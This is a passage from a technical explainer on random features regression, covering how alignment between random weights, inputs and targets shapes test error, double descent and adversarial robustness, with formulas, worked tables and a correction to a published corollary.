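explained share = tr(BΓ)² / (‖B‖²(‖Γ‖² + 1/m)) = α² · m‖Γ‖²/(1 + m‖Γ‖²).

The normalised test error is 1 minus this share.

The fraction m‖Γ‖²/(1 + m‖Γ‖²) reflects the sampling noise in M. It equals one half at m = 1/‖Γ‖², which is roughly the number of directions over which the weights spread (exactly d when Γ = I/d). With many more features than that, M approaches Γ. The model then predicts a rescaled copy of xᵀΓx − 1, whatever the target is, and the best such copy explains a fraction α² of the variance.

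When the random weights are isotropic, the m adjustable output weights do little more than rescale one fixed function. Exploiting the differences between individual features recovers only about 2m/d² of the part of the target that M misses. This fraction is about 4% at d = 450 and m = 4,500, and it vanishes as d grows with m/d fixed. It becomes substantial only when m is of order d²/2, the number of independent entries in a symmetric matrix. The limit α² is therefore a plateau, which for isotropic weights lasts while m is much larger than d and much smaller than d².

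Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem covers a broad class of nonlinear activations with mean zero, and the plateau is at α² for all those with a component at Hermite degree 2. The activation affects only how fast the model approaches the plateau as ρ = m/d grows. For isotropic weights and ρ = 1, the quadratic activation reaches half of the plateau, while a ReLU with its mean subtracted reaches 28%. ReLU features also contain linear parts, which the target lacks and the output weights have to cancel. At ρ = 10, the quadratic activation reaches 91% and the ReLU 89%. The theorem also requires the largest eigenvalue of Γ to be at most of order 1/d, so it excludes weights that concentrate on a few directions.

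### When half the directions matter

Let half of B's eigenvalues be 1 and the other half 0, so the target is the sum of x_i² − 1 over half the coordinates. Then ‖B‖² = d/2. For isotropic weights, Γ = I/d, tr(BΓ) = 1/2 and ‖Γ‖² = 1/d, which gives α² = 0.5. The explained share is 0.5 · ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.25 at ρ = 1, and it never exceeds 0.5 on the plateau.

If Γ is instead proportional to B, then α = 1. The weights spread over d/2 directions, so ‖Γ‖² = 2/d and the explained share is 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ). This share is 2/3 at ρ = 1 and tends to 1 as ρ grows. The table also includes intermediate cases, in which the weights have a given share of their variance in those d/2 directions.

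| Share of weight variance on the relevant half | α² | Test error, ρ = 1 | Test error, ρ = 10 | Test error, plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 (isotropic) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 |

When a quarter of the weight variance falls on the relevant half, using ten times as many features reduces the error only from 0.94 to 0.91. Shifting the variance towards the relevant half reduces the error much more, and even an imperfect match can remove most of it.

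Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations in 2019 with d = 450 and a diagonal B whose entries were drawn from an exponential distribution. This target also has α² close to 0.5 for isotropic weights. They fitted between 45 and 4,500 features to 500,000 samples, and the measured errors closely followed the formula for isotropic weights and for Γ proportional to B.

Perfect alignment is impossible when B has eigenvalues of both signs, because Γ is a covariance matrix and has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot be proportional to B. One such target is the difference of two sums of squares on which random features did no better than a constant. Here tr B = 0, so isotropic weights give α = 0. The best Γ puts all the weights on one half of the coordinates, which raises α² only to 0.5.

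The same alignment matters for classification. Suppose two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, both have mean zero but have covariance matrices I − Δ and I + Δ. On the plateau, Ghorbani and colleagues' formula for the mean squared error in predicting the label becomes

1/(1 + α²‖Δ‖²/2),

where α now compares Δ with Γ. If ‖Δ‖² = 8, perfectly aligned weights reach an error of 0.2, weights with α² = 0.5 reach 0.33, and weights with α = 0 cannot separate the classes at all.

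### Finite data and double descent

Extra features can increase the test error when the model is trained on n samples, although they never do with unlimited data. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) computes the exact error for inputs uniform on a sphere and isotropic weights, in the limit where n, m and d grow in proportion. With no ridge penalty or a very small one, the error follows the double descent curve, with its peak near m = n.

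The peak comes from the size of the output weights. When m is well below n, no output weights fit every label, so least squares averages over the samples. At m = n the feature matrix Φ is square, so usually only one set of weights fits all the labels, and these weights are very large because Φ has singular values close to zero. When m exceeds n, many sets of weights fit the labels. Training then gives the set with the smallest norm, and that norm falls as m grows.

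In ordinary linear regression, the peak comes entirely from noise in the labels. Mei and Montanari found that random features also produce a peak with noiseless labels and a linear target. They showed this for ReLU features and n = 3d, where the error rises sharply at m = 3d. The ReLU features contain nonlinear parts that the target lacks, and the fit has to cancel these at the training points. Nonlinear parts of the target have a similar effect, because when n and m are proportional to d, the model can learn only the linear part and the rest acts as extra noise.

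A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. For a fixed penalty, Mei and Montanari repeatedly found the lowest error at m far above n. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the best penalty is vanishingly small, so the best model interpolates the training data. Their theorem takes n, m and d to infinity before taking the penalty to zero. They conjectured, but did not prove, that exact interpolation gives the same error.

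### Inputs with preferred directions

Mei and Montanari's inputs and weights have no preferred direction, so all linear targets of the same size are equally hard. To see what changes when the inputs do have preferred directions, it helps to write w = Γ^(1/2)u, where u is a standard Gaussian vector. Then

w·x = u·(Γ^(1/2)x).

A model with weights from N(0, Γ) and inputs x is thus the same as one with isotropic weights and inputs Γ^(1/2)x. For test error, making the weights larger along a direction has the same effect as making the inputs vary more along it. (The equivalence does not extend directly to robustness, since the transformation also stretches an attacker's perturbations.)

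Mel and Pennington (2022), in *Anisotropic Random Feature Regression in High Dimensions*, studied Gaussian inputs with an arbitrary covariance matrix Σ, a noisy linear target β·x and isotropic weights. They use "weight-data alignment" to mean the alignment between the target's coefficients β and Σ, not a property of the frozen weights. Of two targets with equal variance, the first is more strongly aligned if the ratio of its squared coefficient to the second's along each eigenvector of Σ never decreases as the input variance along the eigenvector increases.

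Mel and Pennington proved from their error formula that stronger alignment never increases the test error, for any ratio of features to samples and any noise level. The same is true of the bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging predictions over training sets and random weights. Stronger alignment can raise or lower the variance, which measures how much predictions change across training sets and random weights. The error formula relies on replacing each nonlinear feature with a linear part plus independent noise, a step they did not fully justify in the paper. Their simulations with 4,000 samples agreed well with the formula.

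Alignment does not remove double descent. In Mel and Pennington's example with two groups of directions, one with larger variance than the other, the error peaked near m = n at every level of alignment they tried. Unequal variances can also make the error drop steeply at other values of m. When half of the directions had 100,000 times the variance of the other half and the activation was almost linear, the error fell abruptly at m = d/2, where there are enough features to capture all the high-variance directions. Stronger alignment made this drop larger. Choosing the best ridge penalty removed the peak at m = n but not the drop at m = d/2.

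For nonlinear targets, preferred directions can also change the number of features the model needs by orders of magnitude. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, considered a target that depends on only d₀ of the d input directions. The inputs have variance r² along each of those d₀ directions and variance 1 along the others. The weights are isotropic. The staircase of about d^ℓ features for degree ℓ then reappears with d replaced by an effective dimension:

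d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

d_eff is roughly the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance along one relevant direction. For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the values used in the simulations, the table gives the approximate number of features beyond which the model can learn quadratic targets, ignoring constants.

| Variance r² along the relevant directions | Effective dimension | Features for quadratic targets |
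|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

At r² = 64, the random features model does about as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. Increasing r² further brings no improvement on this scale. The same rule applies to the number of samples in kernel ridge regression, which needs about d_eff^ℓ samples for degree ℓ. In simulations with a degree-4 polynomial target, the error curves for different r² nearly coincided once Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled the number of features according to the effective dimension.

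They also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of clothing. Most of the variation in these images, and most of the information about the label, is at low spatial frequencies. On the original images, a random features model with 321,126 features was about as accurate as a trained two-layer network with the same number of parameters. They then added high-frequency noise to the training and test images, which made the input variances more equal. Random features and kernel methods quickly lost accuracy, while the trained network lost much less.

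In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the low-frequency part of each image with random noise that had the same covariance. The inputs kept their dominant directions, but those directions no longer carried information about the label. Kernel methods again lost accuracy much faster than trained networks, on both Fashion-MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Large differences in input variance therefore help a kernel only if the target depends on the high-variance directions.

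### Alignment with the kernel's eigenfunctions

The kernel's eigenfunctions e_i and eigenvalues μ_i depend on the inputs, the weights and the activation together, so they allow one definition of alignment that covers all these cases. Let s_i be the share of the target's variance that lies along e_i. A target is well aligned if most of its variance lies along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the error of kernel ridge regression in these terms. For noiseless labels, the normalised test error is

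(1/(1 − γ)) Σ_i s_i (ν/(μ_i + ν))², with γ = (1/n) Σ_i (μ_i/(μ_i + ν))².

The number ν solves Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + ν) + λ/ν = n and acts as a threshold. The model learns components whose eigenvalues are far above ν and misses those far below it, and ν falls as the number of samples grows. Label noise with variance σ² (relative to the target's variance) adds σ²γ/(1 − γ) to the test error, whatever the target is.

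Canatar and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not a proof, but the formula matched experiments even at small sample sizes. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proved a version for a finite number of random features. Under its assumptions, the formula's relative error is typically of order 1/√n + 1/√m, up to logarithms, and the input dimension need not grow. One assumption is that certain quadratic expressions in the eigenfunctions stay close to their means. Many nonlinear models violate this assumption, although the formula also agreed with the paper's experiments on real data.

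Without a ridge penalty, their threshold ν depends only on the smaller of m and n. For m < n, it solves Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + ν) = m, and the noiseless error simplifies to

(1/(1 − m/n)) Σ_i s_i ν/(μ_i + ν).

The prefactor 1/(1 − m/n) produces the double descent peak, and the sum measures the misalignment.

The result for quadratic targets follows from this expression. With unlimited data, the prefactor is 1. For the activation t² − 1, the kernel's leading non-constant eigenfunction is approximately a multiple of xᵀΓx − 1, with eigenvalue 2‖Γ‖², and α² is the share of the target that lies along it. The remaining eigenvalues are of order 1/d², too small to matter when m is proportional to d, and ν is about 2/m. The model therefore explains α² · 2‖Γ‖²/(2‖Γ‖² + 2/m), which matches the earlier formula.

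To see how alignment and double descent interact, suppose a kernel has 100 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and 10,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and a model trains on 500 noiseless samples without a ridge penalty. Defilippis and colleagues' formula gives these normalised test errors.

| Where the target's variance lies | m = 200 | m = 450 | m = 2,000 | Kernel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the 100 leading eigenfunctions | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
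| Nine tenths in the leading 100 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| All in the other 10,000 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The fully misaligned target gives an error above 1 at every width, which is worse than predicting a constant. This happens because the model fits the training labels with functions that do not generalize to new inputs. In the kernel limit, a target with a tenth of its variance outside the leading eigenfunctions has an error of 0.12, nearly all of which comes from that tenth. The error peaks near m = n even for the fully aligned target.

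Canatar and colleagues illustrated alignment with handwritten digits from MNIST. They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks in which every layer trains but the weights barely move. The kernel's eigenvalues were almost the same for telling 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s, but the leading eigenfunctions captured more of the 0-versus-1 target, and the error on that task fell faster with the number of samples. Their formula implies a more general result for any two targets with the same kernel and input distribution. If, for every k, the first k eigenfunctions capture at least as large a share of one target's variance as of the other's, then that target's normalised error is at least as low at every sample size.

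For most input distributions, nobody knows the eigenfunctions exactly, so it is hard to predict which targets are well aligned. *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, August 2026) works this out for kernel ridge regression with polynomial kernels and Gaussian inputs whose variances follow a power law. The j-th direction has variance proportional to j^(−a), so a larger a means more unequal variances.

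For a between 0 and 1, the effective dimension grows like d^(1−a). If the target depends strongly enough on the high-variance directions, the model needs about d^(ℓ(1−a)) samples to learn its degree-ℓ part, instead of d^ℓ. With a = 0.25 and d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a million for the quadratic part, and 5.6 million instead of a billion for the cubic part. If the target's coefficients fall off too slowly across directions, the model still needs on the order of d^ℓ samples.

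The error from label noise still peaks when n is of order d, d², d³ and so on, however well the target aligns with the inputs, though the peaks get lower as a increases. When all input variances are equal, all eigenfunctions of degree ℓ have the same eigenvalue and cross the threshold ν together, so the model learns the degree-ℓ part of the target at the sample size where the error from noise peaks. Unequal variances spread these eigenvalues out. A well-aligned target depends on the few eigenfunctions that cross the threshold early, whereas most eigenfunctions of that degree cross later and add noise to the prediction without improving the fit.

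When a exceeds 1, the effective dimension stays bounded as d grows. Without a ridge penalty, label noise then adds roughly the same amount to the error at any sample size, but with a fixed penalty this contribution shrinks towards zero as n grows. For well-aligned targets, the remaining error falls as a power of n.

Rizzi and colleagues also considered targets that depend on a single direction, using a conjecture about the eigenfunctions that their numerical tests support. For a between 0 and 1, the full reduction in sample size applies to a target along the highest-variance direction, but there is no reduction for the same function along the lowest-variance direction, where learning the degree-ℓ part still takes on the order of d^ℓ samples.

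## Does misalignment itself make the predictor fragile?

For a quadratic target, misalignment between the random weights and the target makes the predictor less accurate but smoother. Dohmatob and Bietti proved this in 2022 by calculating the gradient energy of the model whose test error Ghorbani and colleagues had calculated three years earlier. Misalignment therefore reduces fragility here, although their description of it as the cause of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can suggest the opposite.

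### The gradient energy of a misaligned model

The setting and notation are those of Ghorbani and colleagues' theorem for the quadratic target f⋆(x) = xᵀBx − tr B, except that B now has no negative eigenvalues. The target's gradient is 2Bx, so its gradient energy is 4‖B‖². The normalised gradient energy is the predictor's gradient energy divided by the target's. It is 1 for a predictor as steep as the target and less than 1 for a smoother one.

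Dohmatob and Bietti's theorem gives this quantity in the limit where m and d grow at a fixed ratio ρ = m/d. It keeps the earlier theorem's conditions on Γ and the activation, and also requires the activation to have a component at Hermite degree 2, without which the model would learn nothing about a quadratic target. The formula is then α² times a factor that depends on the activation, Γ and ρ but not on B. This factor tends to 1 as ρ grows, so for wide models

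normalised test error → 1 − α²,

normalised gradient energy → α².

Better alignment raises a wide model's accuracy and gradient energy together. A perfectly aligned wide model reproduces the target, so it has the same gradient energy. In the example where half the directions matter, isotropic weights give α² = 0.5, and the wide model's error is half the target's variance, while its gradient energy is half the target's. With α = 0, the model outputs zero everywhere, so its gradient is zero but it captures none of the target.

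Dohmatob and Bietti checked the formulas in a simulation with d = 450 and no ridge penalty. They varied the number of features and compared weights with Γ proportional to B against isotropic weights. The measured errors and gradient energies closely followed the theory. With Γ proportional to B, wider models had lower error but higher gradient energy.

### Why the two numbers add up to one

In the wide limit, the normalised test error and the normalised gradient energy add up to 1. Two facts explain this.

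A least-squares fit without a ridge penalty leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every feature, and so with the predictor f. With ‖f‖² = E[f(x)²], Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖f⋆‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖f⋆ − f‖², so the normalised test error is 1 − ‖f‖²/‖f⋆‖².

Second, for Gaussian inputs the gradient energy is the sum of k‖f_k‖² over all Hermite degrees k, where f_k is the predictor's part at degree k. The target lies entirely at degree 2, so its gradient energy is 2‖f⋆‖². Adding the two normalised quantities gives

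test error + gradient energy = 1 + Σ_k (k − 2)‖f_k‖² / (2‖f⋆‖²).

If the predictor is purely quadratic, every term in the sum vanishes and the total is 1. The activation t² − 1 gives such a predictor at any width, apart from a small constant part that disappears as d grows. The gradient energy is then proportional to the variance that the predictor captures. In the half-and-half example with ρ = 1, the normalised gradient energy is 0.25 for isotropic weights and 0.67 for Γ proportional to B. At ρ = 10, the values are 0.45 and 0.95.

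Other activations introduce components of other degrees. Components of degree 3 and above add gradient energy without helping to predict a quadratic target, so they push the total above 1. Linear components don't help either, but they have less gradient energy per unit of variance than the target, so they pull the total below 1.

Dohmatob and Bietti state that the total tends to 1 whenever m and d grow in proportion. Their formulas give this only in the limit where ρ is also large, or for activations such as t² − 1, for which the extra terms cancel. With isotropic weights and a ReLU with its mean subtracted, the total stays close to 1. It is slightly below 1 for ρ under about 0.8 and rises to at most 1 + 0.075α², near ρ = 3.

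The discrepancy can be much larger for an activation that oscillates quickly. Suppose the activation has ten times as much variance at degree 10 as at degree 2 and none at other degrees. If the weights are isotropic, the target's B is proportional to the identity (so α = 1) and ρ = 9, the test error is 0.55 and the normalised gradient energy is 1.35. The predictor is then steeper than its target despite perfect alignment, so the paper's statement that the random features model is always at least as smooth as the target also requires the wide limit. The extra steepness comes from the activation and shrinks as more features average it out.

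The formula printed for the activation t² − 1, in the paper's Corollary 5.1, is wrong at finite width. It amounts to

α² · (m‖Γ‖²/(2 + m‖Γ‖²))²,

whereas the theorem itself gives

α² · m‖Γ‖²/(1 + m‖Γ‖²),

which also follows from Pythagoras' theorem and Ghorbani and colleagues' test error. For isotropic weights and ρ = 1, the printed version gives α²/9 instead of α²/2. The proof drops one term of the theorem, and the printed statement then has 2/m where the proof has 1/m. Both versions tend to α² for wide models, so the main conclusion stands. An error of this size would have been obvious in the simulation, so the plotted curves presumably came from the theorem.

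### A smaller output, not a steadier one

The relative gradient energy, which adjusts for the size of the output, is 2 for a purely quadratic predictor at every value of α. By this measure, misalignment does not improve robustness.

This is again because the fitted output weights are nearly equal. The target affects only their common size, which is proportional to tr(BΓ). Two targets with equal variance but different alignment therefore give the same fitted function at different scales. This also holds for other activations, as long as α is not close to zero, so for given weights the relative gradient energy doesn't depend on the quadratic target.

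If a smaller output is acceptable, scaling down the output of the perfectly aligned wide model lowers the gradient energy with much less error than misalignment does. Multiplying the output by a number s between 0 and 1 gives a normalised test error of (1 − s)² and a normalised gradient energy of s². With s ≈ 0.71, the gradient energy is 0.5 and the error is 0.086. The misaligned model with α² = 0.5 has the same gradient energy but an error of 0.5, nearly six times as much. A ridge penalty shrinks the output in a similar way, and Dohmatob and Bietti note that increasing the penalty lowers the gradient energy towards zero.

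The term "trade-off" thus covers two different things. Dohmatob and Bietti compare least-squares fits at different alignments, some of which are far from the best available compromise. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, instead looked for predictors whose test error can't be lowered without raising their adversarial risk, or the reverse. For a linear target and inputs that spread equally in all directions, these optimal predictors are all shrunken copies of the target that point in the same direction.

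Mehrabi and colleagues also studied classification, where shrinking the weights has no effect because a linear classifier assigns the same labels when its weights are halved. For two Gaussian classes with opposite means and equal spread in all directions, they found no trade-off between performance on clean inputs and on inputs under attacks measured by Euclidean distance, because the same weight direction was best for both.

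In a third setting, they fitted random features models to random quadratic functions with d = 10, using 500,000 noisy samples and between 250 and 1,000 features. Test error and adversarial risk both fell as the number of features grew, but the trade-off between them remained. Ten dimensions give only 55 quadratic monomials, so this many features should be able to represent nearly all of the target. Misalignment therefore probably does not cause the trade-off in these experiments.

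Unlike misalignment, starting the output weights at random values can make a model both less accurate and steeper. Dohmatob and Bietti considered initial weights with variance 1/m and a ridge penalty λ on how far training moves them. Part of the random start remains after training. For the activation t² − 1, it adds about 4(λ/(2 + λ))² to the gradient energy and half as much to the test error, before normalisation. With λ = 2 and ‖B‖ = 1, both normalised quantities rise by 0.25. The added amounts don't depend on α, and they vanish when λ is zero.

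### Which model does better under attack?

A misaligned model is far from perfect, so its gradient energy alone does not determine its adversarial risk, which needs a separate calculation.

Take the half-and-half example again, with wide models and large d. With isotropic weights, the fitted predictor is ½(‖x‖² − d). Its gradient at x is x itself, with length close to √d, so an attacker who moves the input by r can change the output by about r√d. The attacker picks the direction that adds to the existing error, which is roughly Gaussian with variance d/2. Averaging the squared result and dividing by the target's variance, d, gives an adversarial risk of

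0.5 + 1.13r + r².

The perfectly aligned model has no error at r = 0, but its gradient is √2 times as long as the misaligned model's. Its risk is 2r². The table also includes the aligned model with its output multiplied by 0.71, which gives it the same gradient energy as the misaligned model. A predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 1 at every r.

| Attack size r | Misaligned, α² = 0.5 | Aligned, α² = 1 | Aligned, shrunk by 0.71 |
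|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 1.5 | 4.44 | 4.50 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 6.76 | 8.00 | 5.02 |

The misaligned model has lower risk than the aligned one only when the attack size r exceeds about 1.47. At that point both have a risk of about 4.3, more than four times that of predicting zero. For d = 450, where inputs have a typical length of 21, an attack of this size moves each input by about 7% of its length. The shrunken aligned model has lower risk than the misaligned one at every attack size.

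The same ordering holds for other values of α. If the error is roughly Gaussian, a wide model with alignment α has a risk of

(1 − α²) + 2α²r² + 2.26·r·α√(1 − α²).

This can fall below 2r² only if 2r² exceeds 1, and the aligned model is then already worse than a constant predictor. So no attack size makes a misaligned model both better than the aligned one and worth using.

The term proportional to r explains why the misaligned model suffers so early. Mehrabi and colleagues derived a similar term for an attacker who may shift the whole input distribution, moving some inputs further than others as long as the root mean square distance is at most r. To first order, such an attack adds

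2r · √(E[(f(x) − f⋆(x))²‖∇f(x)‖²])

when the labels are noiseless. It multiplies error by slope, so it is zero for a perfect predictor, however steep. In the example above it equals 1.41r for the misaligned model. That is more than the 1.13r for an attacker with a fixed distance per input, because the freer attacker can spend more of the budget on inputs where the error is already large.

### When misalignment does cause fragility

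These results assume a purely quadratic target, Gaussian inputs without preferred directions, and unlimited noise-free data. They also concern only the alignment between the random weights and the target. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses "misalignment" in a different sense. It studies trained image models and compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those of the inputs that a network assigns to a class. More robust networks had slightly higher alignment in this sense, though still barely above chance. Because this alignment is a different quantity from α, the finding neither supports nor contradicts the theorem.

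Part of the answer depends on the target's degree. Suppose the target is linear along a single direction, the features are ReLUs with their mean subtracted, and ρ = 1. The weights are isotropic except along the target's direction, where their variance can be above or below average. The random-matrix approximations behind Dohmatob and Bietti's theorem then give the following values for large d.

| Weight variance along the target's direction, relative to average | Test error | Normalised gradient energy | Relative gradient energy |
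|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 2.00 |

The misaligned model is still smoother in absolute terms, but relative to the size of its output it is now nearly twice as steep as the well-aligned one. To fit a direction that the weights barely cover, the model has to use features that consist mostly of other components. The ReLUs' nonlinear parts then make up more than half of the output's variance, and they are steeper than the linear target. This can't happen with a quadratic target and the activation t² − 1, because the features and target have the same degree. Adding features reduces the effect, and at ρ = 10 the relative gradient energy in the last row falls from 2.00 to 1.50.

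Misalignment can also make a model sensitive to input changes that don't affect the target. An attack on a perfectly aligned model changes its output only by changing the target too, and the usual definition of adversarial risk ignores the change in the target. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate out the attacks that leave the target's value unchanged, which they call consistent attacks.

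For a linear target with coefficient vector w⋆, a consistent attack has to be orthogonal to w⋆. Only the part of the fitted classifier's coefficient vector that is also orthogonal to w⋆ can then affect the prediction. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For standard Gaussian inputs and attacks of length at most r, the share of inputs whose predicted label a consistent attack can flip is

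2Φ(r√(1 − c²)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With r = 1, this is 61% for c = 0.5, 34% for c = 0.9 and zero for c = 1. An unrestricted attacker can flip 68% of the labels whatever c is. Better alignment between the fitted classifier and the target therefore leaves the total number of vulnerable inputs unchanged, but it removes the attacks that exploit a mistake of the model.

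The same distinction applies to the quadratic problem. In the wide limit the predictor is a multiple of xᵀΓx − 1, so its gradient points along Γx, while the target's gradient points along Bx. If B, like Γ, spreads over many directions, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is close to α at a typical input. A fraction of about 1 − α² of the predictor's squared gradient norm therefore lies in directions along which the target does not change to first order.

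In the half-and-half example, the misaligned predictor ½(‖x‖² − d) responds as strongly to the coordinates that the target ignores as to the relevant ones, so half of its gradient energy is misplaced. The aligned predictor doesn't respond to the ignored coordinates. The misplaced part is α²(1 − α²) times the target's gradient energy. It is largest at α² = 0.5, where this factor equals 0.25, and falls to zero at α² = 1 and at α² = 0, where the model responds to nothing.

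The choice of definition also reverses the comparison under strong attacks. If adversarial risk compares the prediction at the shifted input with the target's value at that same input, the aligned model's risk is zero for every r. The misaligned model's risk in this example stays at 0.5 + 1.13r + r², because its error function happens to have the same gradient length as its output.

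## Does fitting finite, noisy data make the model fragile?

The results on misalignment assume unlimited, noise-free data. Real training sets are finite and their labels contain errors, which an overparametrised model trained without a ridge penalty fits exactly. For most common activations, fitting them makes a random features model's output change sharply with small changes in the input, even when the weights suit the target, and adding features does not help.

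### Why fitting noise takes steep slopes

In one dimension, fitting noisy labels exactly makes the model fragile because neighbouring inputs are close together. If n inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbours are about 1/n apart. Label noise with standard deviation τ makes neighbouring labels differ by about τ, so a curve through all the points has slopes of order τn.

In high dimensions, two random inputs of length √d are about √(2d) apart, so a model can fit both labels with a slope of order τ/√d. This corresponds to a sensitivity of order τ, which is harmless.

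The steepness comes instead from the model's limited ability to treat each training point separately. Take a linear predictor f(x) = w·x with inputs of length √d and n well below d, so that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. Fitting noise of size τ in one label adds to w a component of length about τ/√d along that input. By Pythagoras, the n components have a combined length of about τ√(n/d), and multiplying by the input length gives a sensitivity of about τ√n. Each correction is small, but a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so all n corrections affect the slope at every test input.

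### How many parameters smooth interpolation needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that almost any model with too few parameters pays a similar price. Suppose the model has p fitted parameters and its training error is below the noise variance τ² by some margin. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

largest sensitivity ≥ (margin/τ) · √(nd/p),

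where the largest sensitivity is the input length times the steepest slope anywhere. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but keeping the largest sensitivity bounded takes about nd. The theorem assumes parameters of at most polynomial size and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with gentle slopes rarely strays far from its mean. Gaussian inputs and inputs uniform on a sphere have this property.

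The proof is a counting argument. Let the labels be random signs, scale the inputs to length 1, and fix a function f with steepest slope L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, f cannot be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. For at least one of these values, the probability that f is close to it is at most about exp(−d/L²), so f fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

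In a random features model, only the output weights count as parameters, so p = m. With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and m = 20,000, the bound is about 22, ignoring constants. Lowering it to 1 requires ten million features.

The bound is close to the best possible for models in general. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth interpolating function, described by n(d + 1) numbers, by placing a bump of height y_i and radius 1 around each training input on the unit sphere. A typical new input is about 1.4 away from every training input and so lies outside every bump, where the function is zero and flat. The function's gradient energy is therefore almost zero, even though it fits all the noise.

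The law therefore implies nothing about gradient energy, which is an average. It also gives only a necessary condition for robustness, since a model with far more than nd parameters may still be steep. It applies only when the labels are noisy, because without noise the model might contain a smooth function that equals the target. Regularisation can also avoid the law's conclusion. If training stops when the training error reaches the noise variance, the margin and the bound are both zero.

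Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with 2018 experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they called highly speculative. They guessed that its 60,000 images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which implies that a robust model needs one to ten million parameters. In the 2018 experiments, networks trained to resist attacks reached about 90% accuracy under attack with 200,000 parameters and 95% with three million.

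Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers other input distributions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers cases such as vector-valued predictions and training data that form a Markov chain.

The limit on parameter size is harder to remove, since Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. But in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that the law holds without this limit, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. This is because each unit puts a kink in the function, and kinks along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so a function with gentle slopes cannot contain a strong kink. Shmalo's bound, of order √(n/m), allows for trained first-layer weights,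 so it also covers ReLU random features models, though for them it is weaker than √(nd/m) by a factor of √d.

### Memorising labels with random features

Random features models cannot place isolated bumps so freely, and in them even the typical slope grows with the sample. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proved this for inputs uniform on the unit sphere, isotropic weights and noisy labels. If m and d grow in proportion, every least-squares or ridge fit satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

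root mean square sensitivity ≥ (τ² − training error) · √n.

On the unit sphere, sensitivity equals the length of the gradient, so the left-hand side is the square root of the gradient energy. Dohmatob counts only slopes along the sphere. The same bound holds in the kernel limit if n is below d by a fixed fraction and the activation has a linear part. In this range, a model that memorises noise is steep even with infinitely many features, although the law of robustness gives a bound of zero in that case.

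When n is proportional to d, √n is of the same order as √d, the sensitivity of a perfect predictor for a linear target of variance 1. The rate √n alone therefore does not prove that noise has done damage. Judging the damage requires comparing the slopes that noise adds with those needed to fit the target.

Dohmatob also proved a matching upper bound when n, m and d grow in proportion, except at m = n without a ridge penalty. In that case the sensitivity grows faster than √n because the output weights become very large, as in double descent. A fixed ridge penalty removes this peak but leaves the rate √n unchanged. In experiments with d = 300 and m = 600, the sensitivity peaked at the same sample sizes as the test error, near n = m for some activations and also near n = d. Larger penalties lowered the sensitivity and flattened the peaks.

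### Extra features do not remove the steepness

The law of robustness leaves open whether a random features model becomes robust once m exceeds nd. Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that it usually does not. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The inputs have mean zero and length √d, and they satisfy isoperimetry.
- The weights are isotropic Gaussian vectors with typical length 1.
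- The activation σ is nonlinear and smooth, like tanh or a smoothed ReLU, and its derivative has a nonzero mean, E[σ′(t)] ≠ 0, for a standard Gaussian t.
- The number of features m is much larger than both n and d, though (log m)⁸ must be much smaller than d.
- The number of samples n is much smaller than d^1.5.
- The labels contain independent noise of fixed variance.

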